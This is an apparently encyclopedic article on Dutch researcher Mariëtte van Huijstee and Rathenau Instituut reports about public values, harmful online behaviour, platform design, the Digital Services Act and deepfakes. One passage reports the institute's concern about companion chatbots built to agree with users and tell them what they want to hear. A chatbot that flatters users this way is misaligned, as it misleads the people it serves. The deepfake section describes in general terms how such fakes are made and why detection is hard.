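# Mariëtte van Huijstee and the Rathenau Instituut's reports on AI and the digital society

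## Van Huijstee, the Rathenau Instituut and the idea of public values

Mariëtte van Huijstee is a Dutch social scientist and a research coordinator at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, a publicly funded institute that advises the Dutch and European parliaments on science and technology. Much of its work is technology assessment, which studies the social effects of a technology to inform politicians and public debate. Van Huijstee has co-written reports there on harmful behaviour online, on deepfakes and on the dependence of public bodies on a few large technology companies. The institute's digital work, including hers, relies on the idea of public values. These are things a society believes technology should respect, such as privacy, autonomy, security, human dignity, justice and a fair balance of power. Some of her colleagues set out the idea at length in a 2017 study.

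### From multinationals to technology companies

Van Huijstee received her doctorate in 2009 from the Copernicus Institute for Sustainable Development and Innovation. Her dissertation was about how businesses and non-governmental organisations interact and how this influences corporate social responsibility (CSR). According to her staff profile at the Rathenau Instituut, she then worked as a senior researcher at SOMO, the Dutch centre for research on multinationals, and chaired the CSR Platform, a Dutch network of civil-society organisations. She also lectured at the Open University, where she helped develop a course on corporate responsibility for sustainable development.

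The staff profile lists Van Huijstee as a coordinator, and the Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), lists her as a research coordinator. She leads a team of researchers who study the dominance of multinational platform companies, the effects of new technologies such as immersive technology (virtual and augmented reality), and the design of the future digital society.

Her earlier field, responsible business conduct, concerns what a company owes to the people its business affects, including its suppliers' workers. Two international texts set the standard, the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of June 2011. Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017), in *Urgent Upgrade*, summarise the UN principles as three pillars: states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility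 to respect them, and victims need a route to redress. The principles are authoritative but not legally binding. A company that follows them looks for risks to human rights in its own operations and its supply chain, and prevents violations where it can, without waiting for a court order.

The European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* profile of her describes her as an expert on the international rules for responsible business conduct who studies the social responsibility of platform companies. This documents the continuity of subject between her earlier work and her later reports. We can only infer that the reports apply the UN or OECD standard to online platforms, and this inference needs care because she wrote them with colleagues.

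### An institute that works for parliament

The institute is named after Gerhart Rathenau, a former director of the Philips research laboratory, who chaired a government advisory group on the social effects of micro-electronics at the end of the 1970s. The group recommended that somebody systematically monitor the impact of new technology. The Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment was founded in 1986 and renamed after Rathenau in 1994.

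The institute's present legal basis is the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), a decree of the education minister. The decree requires the institute to contribute to public debate and political judgement on issues arising from science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects. The institute should serve both chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament in particular. Its second task, which dates from 2005, is to study how the Dutch science system works.

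The government funds the Rathenau Instituut and appoints its board, so it could in principle put pressure on the institute, but the decree limits this. The minister appoints the chair and up to eight other board members on the nomination of the sitting board, after consulting the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) and the government's scientific council. The board adopts the work programme, which the minister sends to parliament with any comments of their own. The academy employs the staff and manages the institute, but must guarantee its independence in matters of content. If the academy and the institute disagree about that independence, either can go to the minister, who may appoint a mediator whose advice binds both.

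In 2025 the institute had an income of €7.1 million, including a basic grant of €6.0 million from the education ministry, paid through the academy. Outside projects and secondments brought in the other €1.1 million, equal to 18% of the grant, and the institute aims to keep this share under 20%. Before accepting an outside project, it checks that the work fits its legal task and meets conditions such as the freedom to publish the results. These rules protect the institute from instruction better than from a budget cut, since one ministry supplies more than four fifths of its money.

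One recent commission gives some idea of how well the arrangement works. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) asked the institute how digital technology might change human contact over ten years, and what that would mean for the intelligence services. *Signalen voor de toekomst* ("Signals for the future", December 2025) warned against overlooking citizens' fundamental rights and urged lawmakers to set limits on the use of new data sources. The report was not flattering to the AIVD, though one case cannot show that the same is true of every commission.

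The institute reaches members of parliament in several ways besides its long reports. In an introduction for newly elected members, the Rathenau Instituut (2023) offered to send short papers with recommendations, called messages to parliament, before debates in its fields. It also takes part in roundtables and technical briefings. Before a roundtable, the invited organisation usually sends the committee a short position paper. Committees can request research directly from the institute, without going through a ministry or needing a formal motion.

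In September 2025 the Committee on Digital Affairs of the House of Representatives used that last route to ask for a study of recommendation algorithms and election interference. The institute sent its first findings after the October election. It reported that without the platforms' internal data, outsiders can hardly establish whether there was coordinated interference. Van Huijstee spoke for the institute that year at a roundtable on digital sovereignty in central government.

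It is harder to say how much all this changes. After the institute's study of online tracking, which the House had also requested, the responsible state secretary wrote in December 2025 that he took the institute's concerns seriously, but this reply falls short of a change in policy.

### The Senate's question and *Urgent Upgrade*

*Urgent Upgrade*, the study that set out the institute's list of public values, began with a request from the Senate. In September 2014, about a year after the newspaper NRC reported on leaked documents about the Dutch intelligence services, senators were debating privacy and the oversight of those services. Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a motion, with signatures from six parties, asking the government to have the Rathenau Instituut explore whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethical aspects of a digitising society. The interior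 ministry passed on the request a year later, and the study appeared in February 2017. Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote it; van Huijstee was not a co-author.

Kool and colleagues claim that earlier digitisation mostly collected data, while newer systems work in a loop, measuring people or objects, analysing the measurements and immediately using the results to act on the physical world. A smart thermostat does this with the temperature of a house, and a social media company does it with a user's news feed. Data protection covers only part of what can go wrong once systems intervene as well as observe. Kool and colleagues drew seven themes from the scientific literature on robotics, biometrics, platforms, artificial intelligence and other fields.

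| Theme | Issues under it | An example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Data protection, mental and spatial privacy, surveillance | Researchers inferring sexual preference and political views from Facebook "likes" |
| Autonomy | Freedom of choice and expression, manipulation, paternalism | Facebook removing, then restoring, the 1972 photograph of a girl fleeing napalm |
| Safety and security | Information security, identity fraud, physical safety | Wireless pacemakers open to hackers |
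| Control over technology | Transparency, accountability, unpredictability | The "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading systems interacted in ways nobody foresaw |
| Human dignity | Dehumanisation, loss of skills, unemployment | The question of how much human contact care with robots should keep |
| Equity and equality | Discrimination, exclusion, stigmatisation | Women seeing fewer advertisements for senior jobs than men with similar profiles |
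| Balance of power | Unfair competition, exploitation, dependence on companies | UberPop running for almost a year after the Dutch ban of December 2014 |

A public value in this sense is broader than a legal right. People valued privacy, for example, long before the Netherlands wrote it into the constitution as Article 10 in 1983, and a data protection act later set out in more detail how organisations may process personal data. Each step made the value easier to enforce but also narrower. A camera that reads a person's mood from tiny movements of the face threatens something most people would call privacy, whether or not the drafters of a particular statute foresaw it. Other items on the list, such as a fair balance of power, do not correspond to any single fundamental right.

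The difference between a public value and a consumer preference matters just as much, because companies often point to what users choose. Somebody who joins WhatsApp because all their friends are there has expressed a preference, but we can infer little from that choice about whether one company should hold such a dominant position. Leaving also becomes harder as the network grows.

Chatbots that act as friend, lover or therapist are a newer example. Their designers make them agree with the user and remember personal details, and many users presumably like that. In *Van ‘klantreis’ naar mensenrechten* ("From 'customer journey' to human rights"), a message to parliament of September 2025, the Rathenau Instituut asked what happens to public debate when people spend much of their time with bots that tell them what they want to hear, a question no individual user faces when opening the app. The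 AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires a label telling people that they are talking to a machine, but the institute argued that this does too little about the attachments users form to these chatbots.

### Who was looking after these values

Kool and colleagues then examined Dutch institutions one by one to see which were dealing with the issues under the seven themes. They found the system fairly well developed for privacy, data protection and security, where regulators were gaining powers and European rules were getting stricter. It was much less developed for discrimination, autonomy, human dignity and the power of dominant platforms. Ministries did not coordinate, supervisors had not worked out who was responsible for what, companies had few agreed duties, and civil society was too weak to push back. They concluded that government, industry and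 society were not yet equipped to deal with these problems.

They compared digitisation with earlier Dutch experience in biotechnology, computing, medical research and animal experiments, and saw little reason to expect a quick repair. For instance, local committees began to review research on human subjects in the 1970s, but a law to regulate the practice came only in 1998.

They answered no to the Senate's actual question. They argued that a committee could not fill the gaps by itself, and that everyone else might leave the difficult issues to it and wait. They added that their own study had already done much of the groundwork. That last argument should be read with a little caution, because the institute was in effect judging whether parliament needed another adviser alongside it. They do acknowledge that the institute is part of the system they were assessing.

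In place of a committee they proposed a programme of five actions:

- a working group across ministries, to form a government view and look into the protection of fundamental rights;
- a stronger position for supervisory bodies, which should agree on who handles what;
- a "Digitisation Agreement" between government, business and civil society, modelled on the Dutch Energy Agreement;
- a national debate on digitisation and public values;
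- regular debates on the subject in both chambers of parliament.

The agreement is the part closest to responsible business conduct. Companies would accept a duty of care for human rights in their digital products and set it out in codes of conduct. They would also assess a product's ethical effects early in its development, much as they already did for privacy. Public services increasingly ran on software from private suppliers, and regulators often lacked the information to inspect it. As part of the proposal for supervisors, Kool and colleagues wanted government to use its position as a buyer to write transparency requirements into its contracts.

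The method suits a study of who pays attention to which issues. The researchers reviewed the literature, traced the activities of institutions up to October 2016 and consulted experts and a supervisory committee of six. This can show that nobody has taken charge of an issue, but not how often an algorithm discriminates or whether a stronger regulator would have prevented it. The EU has since adopted the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms, so the description of the gaps has dated more than the list of values.

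In *Valuable digitalization*, Van Est, de Bakker and colleagues (2019) start from the premise that how Dutch municipalities innovate digitally affects local democracy, the economy, work, social life and the physical environment. Local administrators then identify ten perspectives for socially responsible digitalisation. This involves the people who have to decide on such projects, which a review of scientific literature could not do. However, residents who live with a city's sensors or benefit systems might have identified different perspectives.

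### When two values pull apart

The seven themes are easy to endorse until they conflict, as they soon do in police work. Some forces use software to decide where to send extra officers. The aim is security, one of the seven themes, but the practice may compromise two others, privacy and equal treatment. Kool and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which extra officers in a district record more offences there, the records go back into the software, and the software predicts still more crime in that district. Risk profiles of individuals also put pressure on the presumption of innocence, because the authorities assemble data on people before suspecting them of anything.

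Both sides of a dispute can even be defending security. After the San Bernardino shooting in December 2015, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the lock on a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that such software, in the wrong hands, could unlock every iPhone. The FBI was defending public safety and Apple information security, and the report puts both under one heading.

A list of values does not rank them, so a police chief and a privacy lawyer can both cite *Urgent Upgrade* in support of opposite conclusions. The Rathenau Instituut has not solved this problem with a ranking. Its fullest response is *Digitalisering in dienst van de samenleving* ("Digitalisation in the service of society"), a message to parliament of 16 May 2022. The message starts from proportionality, a principle from human rights law. A digital application is proportionate if the damage it does to a public value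 is in balance with what society gains from it.

The institute warned that the test is not a simple calculation, since both the benefits and the drawbacks of a new system are often uncertain. But it still requires evidence of both. The institute observed that public bodies had acquired many tools for spotting risks early, while the benefits often went unproven. In education, for instance, researchers still knew little about how much pupils learn from digital teaching materials.

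Under this demand, police who use predictive software have to show that it reduces crime. Their own records are poor evidence, because recorded crime rises and falls with the number of officers on the street. They would need an independent measure, such as surveys of victims. If they cannot show a benefit, the system fails the test and nobody has to decide whether security matters more than privacy.

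Cases where the software works are harder, and for these the institute could offer only a procedure. It noted that legal frameworks and ethical codes often give no complete answer, and advised public bodies to build up skill in weighing values, for example with an ethics committee, an ethics adviser or training for the officials involved. It also asked for particular care in exceptional times. It was writing just after the worst of the pandemic and in the first months of the war in Ukraine, when governments were blocking media channels and considering wider powers for intelligence services. It said governments should make the trade-off between values visible, so that parliament can check it and the decision can still be reversed.

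Courts settle some of these conflicts afterwards, once the argument is about a legal right and no longer only about values. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data on fines, debts, benefits and education to look for welfare fraud. The data protection authority and the Senate criticised its effect on privacy, and the government adopted only some of the recommendations. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

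The message of September 2025 comes closer to setting priorities. The government had published a digital strategy that aimed, among other things, to improve the citizen's "customer journey" through public services. The Rathenau Instituut replied that a citizen is more than a customer and that the state, besides providing services, must protect fundamental and human rights. It asked the House to make sure the responsible state secretary put protecting those rights first, and to debate a fundamental reform of digital infrastructure and the business models behind it. It also recommended that the government map the social effects of new technologies early, safeguard rights in upcoming European laws, and reduce dependence on large technology companies throughout the public sector.

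This settles disputes in which a faster or more convenient service would infringe a fundamental right, because the right takes priority. It helps less when there are rights or vital interests on both sides, as in police and intelligence work. *Herziening van de Wiv 2017*, the Rathenau Instituut's message of 20 August 2026 on the revision of the intelligence services act, calls for a good balance between national security and individual rights. Its recommendations are again largely about procedure: setting limits on new data sources and technologies, keeping checks in place when simplifying the rules, and holding the services to their legal task. The decision remains with parliament, and the institute points out that the revision had been off the agenda for some time.

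## Harmful behaviour online and the design of platforms

In *Evil Online* (2018), Dean Cocking and Jeroen van den Hoven described the internet as an environment that inspires, facilitates and encourages harmful and immoral behaviour. The book led the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security to wonder about the situation in the Netherlands, and the ministry's research centre, the WODC, asked the Rathenau Instituut. Van Huijstee and Nieuwenhuizen, with Mathilde Sanders, Eef Masson and Pieter van Boheemen, answered in *Harmful Behaviour Online* (2022), which classifies 22 kinds of behaviour, lists 18 properties of the internet that encourage them, and sets out an agenda for the government. The Dutch original, *Online ontspoord*, dates from 2021.

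The research ran from December 2019 to July 2021. The authors turned the cases in *Evil Online* into search terms for scholarly and news databases, followed the references they found, and read the platforms' own rules of conduct. Fifty-six experts contributed to varying degrees. Fifteen gave interviews, 22 people joined a workshop on possible measures in April 2021, and seven came to a meeting in May to comment on a summary of about 20 pages. The ministry and the WODC each had a representative on the advisory committee, but the institute itself decided how to use the committee's advice.

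### Harmful, immoral and illegal

The study defines behaviour as harmful if it damages individuals, groups or society as a whole, immoral if it goes against a society's moral standards, and illegal only if it breaks a law. People set out moral standards in laws and human rights conventions, but also in unwritten agreements. The study concentrates on a "moral twilight zone" in which a court could often find the boundary but ordinary users cannot.

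Disinformation, meaning false information spread to do harm, is harmful and immoral, but spreading it is not an offence in itself. Posts that promote anorexia ("pro-ana" content) can do great harm, though the people who write them do not always intend any. In 2019 the Dutch health minister saw no reason to ban such content, because a ban could hamper people searching for help. The law can also prohibit behaviour that is not harmful. For example, a hacker who enters a system without permission may commit computer trespass, even if the aim is to expose a flaw and make the system safer.

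Public shaming is the most awkward case because it hurts its target but can also expose racism or abuse that the authorities have ignored. Van Huijstee and colleagues use five conditions from the philosophers Billingham and Parr for when shaming may be justified: it must be proportionate and necessary, respect privacy, contain no abuse, and leave the person a way back into the community. These conditions are hard to meet online because nobody controls how far an accusation spreads. In an adapted real case they describe, the police advise "Manu" not to report a sexual assault for lack of evidence, and he names the man on social media to warn others. Other victims come forward, but strangers publish the man's address and threaten him, and Manu is accused of lying.

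### What the figures cover

The classification sorts the 22 phenomena into six categories, mainly by motive and type of victim. The figures in the table cover the period up to early 2021.

| Category | Phenomena | Examples of figures and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Online information manipulation | Conspiracy thinking, disinformation, sock puppeting (using a false identity to deceive), quackery | Surveys put believers in well-known conspiracies at roughly 9% to 15% of the population; no Dutch figures on sock puppeting or quackery |
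| Digital vigilantism | Paedophile hunting, doxing (publishing private details), shaming and cancelling | Police counted about 250 cases of paedophile hunters going too far between July and November 2020; no totals for doxing or shaming |
| Online hate | Hate speech, discrimination, threats and intimidation | About a tenth of tweets to female politicians contained hatred or aggression |
| Online harassment and violence | Cyberbullying, trolling and griefing, sexual blackmail and revenge porn, grooming, extreme pranks | 4.2% of Dutch people experienced cyberbullying in 2019, up from 3.1% in 2017; no overall figure for grooming |
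| Cyber fraud | Hacking, phishing, catfishing (deceiving a romantic partner about one's identity), cryptofraud | 5.5% were victims of hacking in 2019; police had no figures on catfishing |
| Online self-harm | Extreme challenges, cyber addiction, disturbed eating behaviour | An estimated 16,000 people had a gaming problem, of whom 537 were in treatment; no total for injuries from challenges |

Some of these categories have grown since then. The report mentions fake nude images made with AI, an early use of deepfakes, only in passing, as something the justice minister wanted the WODC to investigate.

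Many of the numbers are missing because victims don't report what happened to them. In 2019 the police heard about only one in eight cases of identity fraud, sales fraud, hacking and cyberbullying taken together. Changes in the number of reports can therefore be misleading. During the first Covid-19 lockdown, reports to Helpwanted.nl, a helpline for victims of online sexual abuse, doubled. But a survey of 1,164 people aged 12 to 25, which the helpline then commissioned, found that the share with a negative sexual experience online had fallen from a third to 28%.

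The authors do not always apply this lesson. They infer that discrimination is growing from a rise in police registrations, from 4,376 in 2016 to 5,487 in 2019. But those registrations also cover offline incidents, and reports to the municipal anti-discrimination services fell over the same years. Estimates also vary with how researchers define and measure the behaviour. In a review of studies of cyberbullying among adolescents, the share of victims ranged from 4% to 57%.

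For these reasons van Huijstee and colleagues declined to rank the phenomena by seriousness or growth, but they concluded that everyone in the Netherlands risks becoming a victim, perpetrator or bystander. That is a reasonable statement about who can be affected, but we cannot tell from the data how likely it is for any one person.

### Eighteen online mechanisms

An online mechanism is a property of the internet or a platform that can inspire harmful behaviour, make it easier or amplify it. The authors collected 18 of these mechanisms from the literature and the interviews and grouped them under six characteristics of the internet. "Virtual reality" here means the feeling that events online are not quite real.

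| Characteristic | Mechanism | How it can encourage harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commonness | Availability | People use the internet for everything, including insults and discrimination |
| | Public accessibility | Private material easily becomes public, while users feel at home and speak without inhibition |
| | Immediacy | Messages take effect at once, so people react before they think |
| | Continuity | The internet never closes, so a victim gets no rest |
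| Connections and networks | Hyper-connectivity | Strangers can contact almost anyone directly, including children |
| | Syndication | Like-minded people find each other easily, and a group makes its behaviour seem normal |
| | Echo chambers | People who see only information they agree with grow more certain of it |
| Growth capacity and perpetuation | Platform scalability and virality | Copying takes no effort, so a post can spread quickly and without a natural limit |
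| | Persistence | Recipients can save and repost what the sender has deleted |
| Escalation | Selection and amplification | Search engines and recommendation algorithms can widen the audience for harmful posts |
| | Attention economy | Platforms and creators earn money from attention, and shocking material attracts it |
| Virtual reality | Dehumanisation | Bullies do not see their victim and may forget that an account belongs to a person |
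| | Entertainment | Threats that are harmless in a game turn up where they are not |
| | Image building | People depend on a good reputation online and react sharply to criticism |
| Disorder | Unclear norms | Each new service starts without settled manners, and few users correct others |
| | Anonymity | Offenders expect no consequences |
| | Apparent lawlessness | Offenders may live in another country, and punishment is rare |
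| | Isolation | People go online alone, without parents or others to correct them |

Most of these mechanisms also do good. Anonymity protects whistle-blowers as well as bullies, and syndication brings together patients with a rare disease. Van Huijstee and colleagues therefore warn against simply removing a mechanism. They also stress that the mechanisms often result from design choices by parties with their own interests.

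This is truer of some items on the list than of others. A company can change how it ranks posts or whether it displays the number of likes. It has much less influence over whether a teenager sits alone in a bedroom with a phone, or whether a suspect lives outside Dutch jurisdiction. The list can help readers notice what might be going on in a case, but it mixes features a designer can adjust with social and legal conditions that need a different remedy.

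### A fictional case of disinformation

A fictional case, partly based on real incidents, shows how several mechanisms work together. Mirjam, a teenager who worries about the climate, meets like-minded people in open Facebook groups and on Twitter. Syndication and hyper-connectivity make this easy. She moves on to private groups on Signal and Telegram, where activists plan campaigns and demonstrations. Many use pseudonyms, and she trusts organisers she has never met. Examples of activists abroad who went unpunished add to the feeling that the law is far away.

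A message in an international Telegram group alleges that the Dutch government is deliberately underreporting nitrogen emissions from livestock farming. Newspapers question the calculations, but Mirjam's contacts tell her that the media are in league with the government. She calls a demonstration in The Hague, which ends in violence between protesters and farmers who believe the government has exaggerated the emissions. The coordinators of her channel turn out to work for a foreign intelligence service, and those of the farmers' channels may too. When the Dutch intelligence service exposes the deception, people trust each other even less. The plot has a precedent in the United States, where the Russian Internet Research Agency organised protests for and against Islam at the same place and time.

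A recommendation algorithm uses data about a person's past behaviour to predict what will hold their attention, and shows it prominently. In this story, the activists know roughly how such algorithms work and use them to make hashtags trend, so that their message reaches people who never looked for it. But the decisive false message spreads through a private chat group, whose members pass it on themselves. A better-designed news feed might have made Mirjam's campaigns less visible, but would probably not have prevented the demonstration.

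Algorithms matter more in another of the fictional cases, about a girl called Samantha who takes part in a dieting challenge on TikTok. The system recommends more videos like the ones she watches to the end, while posts by people who have recovered from anorexia gradually disappear from her screen. Changing the ranking could plausibly help her. Both cases are illustrations, not evidence, since the authors chose which mechanisms to include.

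### Does the design cause the harm?

A literature review with interviews can show that a mechanism is plausible and that people who work with victims recognise it, but it is poorly suited to showing how much harm would remain without that mechanism. The search began with harmful cases and worked back to possible causes, and the study excluded positive behaviour by design. Anonymity features in many of the harmful cases, but it presumably also features in helpful online support groups.

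Some of the research the Rathenau Instituut cites is correlational. Branley and Covey (2017) found that people who see risky behaviour online, such as drug use or disordered eating, are more likely to engage in it offline. What they saw may have influenced them, or people who already had an eating disorder may have looked for such content. Findings on algorithms conflict. Several studies link viewing time to echo chambers and radicalisation, while research by the Dutch Media Authority in 2019 found no evidence that "filter bubbles" trap users in the Netherlands.

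Van Huijstee and colleagues call their study exploratory and point out that social, psychological, cultural and economic factors also shape behaviour. They write that nobody can say with certainty how even something as common as bullying comes about.

To isolate the effect of one design choice, researchers could assign users at random to two versions of a platform, for instance one that ranks posts by expected viewing time and one that shows them in the order they were posted. They would then compare how much abuse each group writes and receives. Because users wouldn't choose their version, a clear difference would point to the ranking rather than to the kind of people who prefer it.

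The report's own examples show why a comparison group is needed. Facebook found that 95% of visitors who saw a warning on an unreliable Covid-19 post did not click through to it. We cannot tell what effect the warning had without knowing how many people would have ignored the post anyway. The report cites stronger evidence from Pennycook and colleagues (2021), whose experiments suggest that prompting users to think about the quality of a post can reduce careless forwarding.

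Experiments also have weaknesses. Users affect each other, so a person with the calmer version still receives abuse from people with the other one. A trial of a few weeks would miss slow changes in what a community regards as normal, and it would be unethical to show teenagers more pro-ana content to see what happens. Only the platform can change its own ranking, so an outside researcher needs its cooperation, or at least its data.

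### An agenda, and the objection from free speech

Van Huijstee and colleagues found that governments and large platforms mostly responded to symptoms, by removing posts or closing accounts after things had gone wrong. Experiments with different designs came mainly from small parties such as Okuna, a social network launched in the Netherlands that carries no advertising and does not track its users. To change this, the authors proposed an agenda with four themes:

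- **Redesigning the online environment.** The government should press for transparent algorithms under independent supervision, consider limits on targeted advertising, and make it easier for users to take their data and contacts to another service.
- **Clarifying online norms.** It should organise a public debate, for example on when anonymity is acceptable, and have platforms involve users in writing the rules.
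- **Protecting people and assisting victims.** It should consider a national helpline, and police officers and youth workers should be more visible online.
- **Strengthening adaptive capacity.** A coordinator should gather knowledge about new kinds of harm, and regulators should work together more closely.

These are options for the government to consider, and the authors did not estimate their costs or effects. Some of the options also fit together poorly. Under the first theme, the authors mention upload filters, which check material before it appears, among the tools the government could subsidise. Under the third, they warn that human rights organisations often regard such filters as an undue restriction of free expression, and they advise the government to be wary of technical quick fixes.

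The main objection to the project also concerns free expression. Critics ask on what authority the state or a company should act against legal speech. "Harmful" is vague, and its meaning differs between cultures. A platform that risks a fine will tend to remove too much, and a government that is allowed to define harm can abuse that power. Even laws against illegal content run into this problem. In 2020 the French constitutional court struck down parts of the Loi Avia, which required platforms to remove certain illegal material within a set time.

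The authors reply that a narrow focus on illegal content leaves people with too little protection, because threats and abuse can drive others, especially women and minorities, out of the public debate. They see no ready-made solution. Their most promising proposal is to regulate the distribution of content rather than the content itself. People would keep the right to say something, but would have no right to have an algorithm spread it to a large audience. They borrow the phrase "freedom of reach" for this distinction, and also propose independent oversight of platforms' content moderation and better appeal procedures for users.

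This answers only part of the objection. People gain little from being allowed to post if nobody sees their posts, and someone must still decide which posts are harmful before a platform can reduce their reach. The proposal is more convincing when the rule applies regardless of the opinion expressed, such as a ban on ranking posts by expected viewing time. Platforms already choose who gets an audience, so such a rule would only change how they choose.

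### From the report to parliament and the Digital Services Act

On 10 February 2022, the House of Representatives' Committee on Digital Affairs held a roundtable on social media, looking for "harmful systematics" in the platforms. In its *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake de rol van social mediaplatformen* (2022), the Rathenau Instituut used its own term, "online mechanisms", and pointed out that these also have good effects. It selected three of the 18 mechanisms: syndication, the attention economy and amplification. The paper is unsigned and does not name a speaker, so the argument is the institute's and not van Huijstee's personally.

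The institute was more cautious about causes than it had been in the 2021 report. It told the committee that there was little scientific evidence for a causal link between social media and polarisation or radicalisation, partly because platforms did not give researchers the data. It cited internal Facebook research, disclosed by the whistle-blower Frances Haugen, according to which the company's algorithms favoured sensational and divisive content. The institute wanted all large platforms to carry out such research regularly and publish it.

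The position paper described the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU was still negotiating, as an opportunity. Van Huijstee and colleagues had feared that the draft dealt only with illegal content. The paper highlighted two other parts of it: a duty for the largest platforms to map and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and access to data for researchers.

Both remained in the final act of October 2022. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year and act to reduce them. These risks include effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors, and the platforms must consider how their recommendation systems contribute. The approach resembles that of *Harmful Behaviour Online* because it addresses legal but harmful material through the design of the service and does not require judging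 each post. Its effectiveness depends largely on how honestly companies assess themselves and how strictly the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, checks their assessments.

The institute has not been satisfied with how the DSA has worked in practice so far. In August 2025 it called for better enforcement, and that autumn a lack of platform data still limited what its election study could establish. Judging enforcement would also require a count of the Commission's investigations and fines.

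By 2026 some Dutch politicians wanted to go further than risk assessments. The coalition agreement that D66, VVD and CDA concluded in January included a ban aimed at recommendation algorithms. In a position paper that June, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) objected that a ban could conflict with freedom of expression. It considered redesigning the algorithms more effective, since this could address the harm while protecting free speech. The 2021 report had essentially the same position.

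### Who gets to design

*Harmful Behaviour Online* starts with what people do to each other. Four years later, in *Inclusief online* ("Inclusive online"), Nieuwenhuizen, Nieuwenhuis, Quirine van Eeden and van Huijstee (2025) looked more closely at the people who make the design choices. The report compares a platform to a town square, where the position of benches and trees influences how people use the space. Users have much less say in the layout of Instagram than residents and an elected council have in the layout of a square.

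Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues studied more than 130 publications and spoke to thirty experts, including designers, scientists and employees of online platforms. They also held design sessions with a group of Dutch LGBTQI+ people. They chose this group because its members face disproportionate online hate but also benefit greatly from places where they can express themselves. The researchers used the participants' experiences to derive five conditions for an inclusive environment: room for self-expression, room for connection, safety and privacy, control and autonomy, and inclusive content moderation.

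Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' model of design choices is easier to act on than a list of 18 mechanisms because it puts the choices in order. Platform owners decide "upstream" on the business model, vision and governance, and these decisions shape the "downstream" choices about data collection and the user interface. A company that earns its money from personalised advertising needs to track its users and hold their attention, which makes a personalised feed the obvious choice. The paper cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on the like button, which often comes without a dislike button. This suits advertisers but gives users fewer ways to protest. If the model is right, limiting screen time does not address the cause of the problem.

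The authors and the design agency Studio idiotēs used the sessions to develop two prototypes, which the Rathenau Instituut's *Inclusive online (summary)* (2025) presents as series of phone screens. The first asks users who they want to share a post with, warns them if it unexpectedly goes viral, and helps them remove it, even from other platforms. The second lets users follow the review of a post step by step, read the reasons for a decision and discuss it with a moderator in a video call.

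Both prototypes are speculative designs, meant to help people imagine an alternative. The sessions can show what participants missed on existing platforms, but not whether the prototypes would reduce hate or whether a platform with millions of users could afford the video calls. The first prototype is also limited by the persistence of online content, which van Huijstee and colleagues described in 2021. Once somebody has taken a screenshot of a post, the person who posted it can no longer be sure of removing it.

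The authors offer two sets of options. One would improve existing platforms through stricter enforcement of the DSA and better content moderation. The authors warn, however, that measures affecting anonymity or access to information can hurt minors and marginalised groups. In 2021 the institute had still suggested examining the pros and cons of an online "surfing licence" that would remove offenders' anonymity, though it recognised the danger to victims and journalists.

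The other set of options would change who designs platforms. It includes a political debate on public digital infrastructure, support for a more open and decentralised range of services, and a greater say for users and marginalised communities in redesigning platforms. This route is more ambitious but harder, because a few companies account for so much internet use that a new service starts with almost none of its users' friends on it. In *Digitale inclusie* (2025), a message to parliament that followed in September, the Rathenau Instituut told members that the government can meanwhile set conditions for the design of online environments, including through the EU, rather than leave design to the companies.

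## Deepfakes and generative AI

Van Huijstee was working on a study of deepfakes while the research for *Harmful Behaviour Online* was still under way. A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds authentic. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) requested the study while the EU was preparing the AI Act and the DSA. For *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature and existing policy, interviewed nine experts and asked experts to review their policy options. Their co-authors were Djurre Das of the Rathenau Instituut, Linda Nierling and Jutta Jahnel of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Murat Karaboga of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, and Martin Fatun of the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences.

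### How deepfakes work and whom they harm

One of the two common techniques the study describes uses an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short description of features such as the expression and the angle of the head, and its decoder rebuilds a face from that description. To swap faces, a developer trains one shared encoder on pictures of two people and a separate decoder for each person. When the second person's decoder rebuilds a face from an encoded picture of the first person, the result is the second person's face with the first person's expression. Software repeats this for every frame of a video.

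A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing programs. One produces images and the other classifies images as real or fake. Each round of training makes the fakes harder to recognise. Many newer generators use diffusion instead, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

Deepfakes are difficult to detect partly because developers can use a good detector to train a better generator, as happens inside a GAN. Detectors look for giveaways such as a face that changes unnaturally between frames. According to van Huijstee and colleagues, small changes in the production method can make a detector much less reliable, and platforms remove some of the traces when they compress videos.

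"Tackling deepfakes in European policy" distinguishes psychological, financial and societal harm. The target of a fake sexual video may face blackmail, bullying or a damaged reputation. Fraudsters can use a cloned voice to obtain a payment, and a fake statement by a chief executive can move a share price. Deepfakes can also mislead voters, courts and foreign governments. One fake may cause several kinds of harm. For example, a manipulated recording in a court case harms both the person it incriminates and the court and, if such cases add up, damages trust in the justice system.

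In the European Science-Media Hub's interview *Mariëtte van Huijstee* (2021), Van Huijstee said that video is so persuasive because most people still intuitively take a video or sound recording as proof that something happened. They are suspicious of a photograph that looks too good because everybody knows about Photoshop. If her own daughter phoned in distress and asked for money, she said, she would have to restrain herself and first check who was calling.

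People can also mistake authentic recordings for deepfakes. Van Huijstee mentioned two Dutch public figures whose authentic statements on the news were so unexpected that viewers thought they were watching deepfakes. The study cites empirical research that found that the mere existence of deepfakes makes people distrust true information as well as false. This distrust makes it easier to deny a genuine recording.

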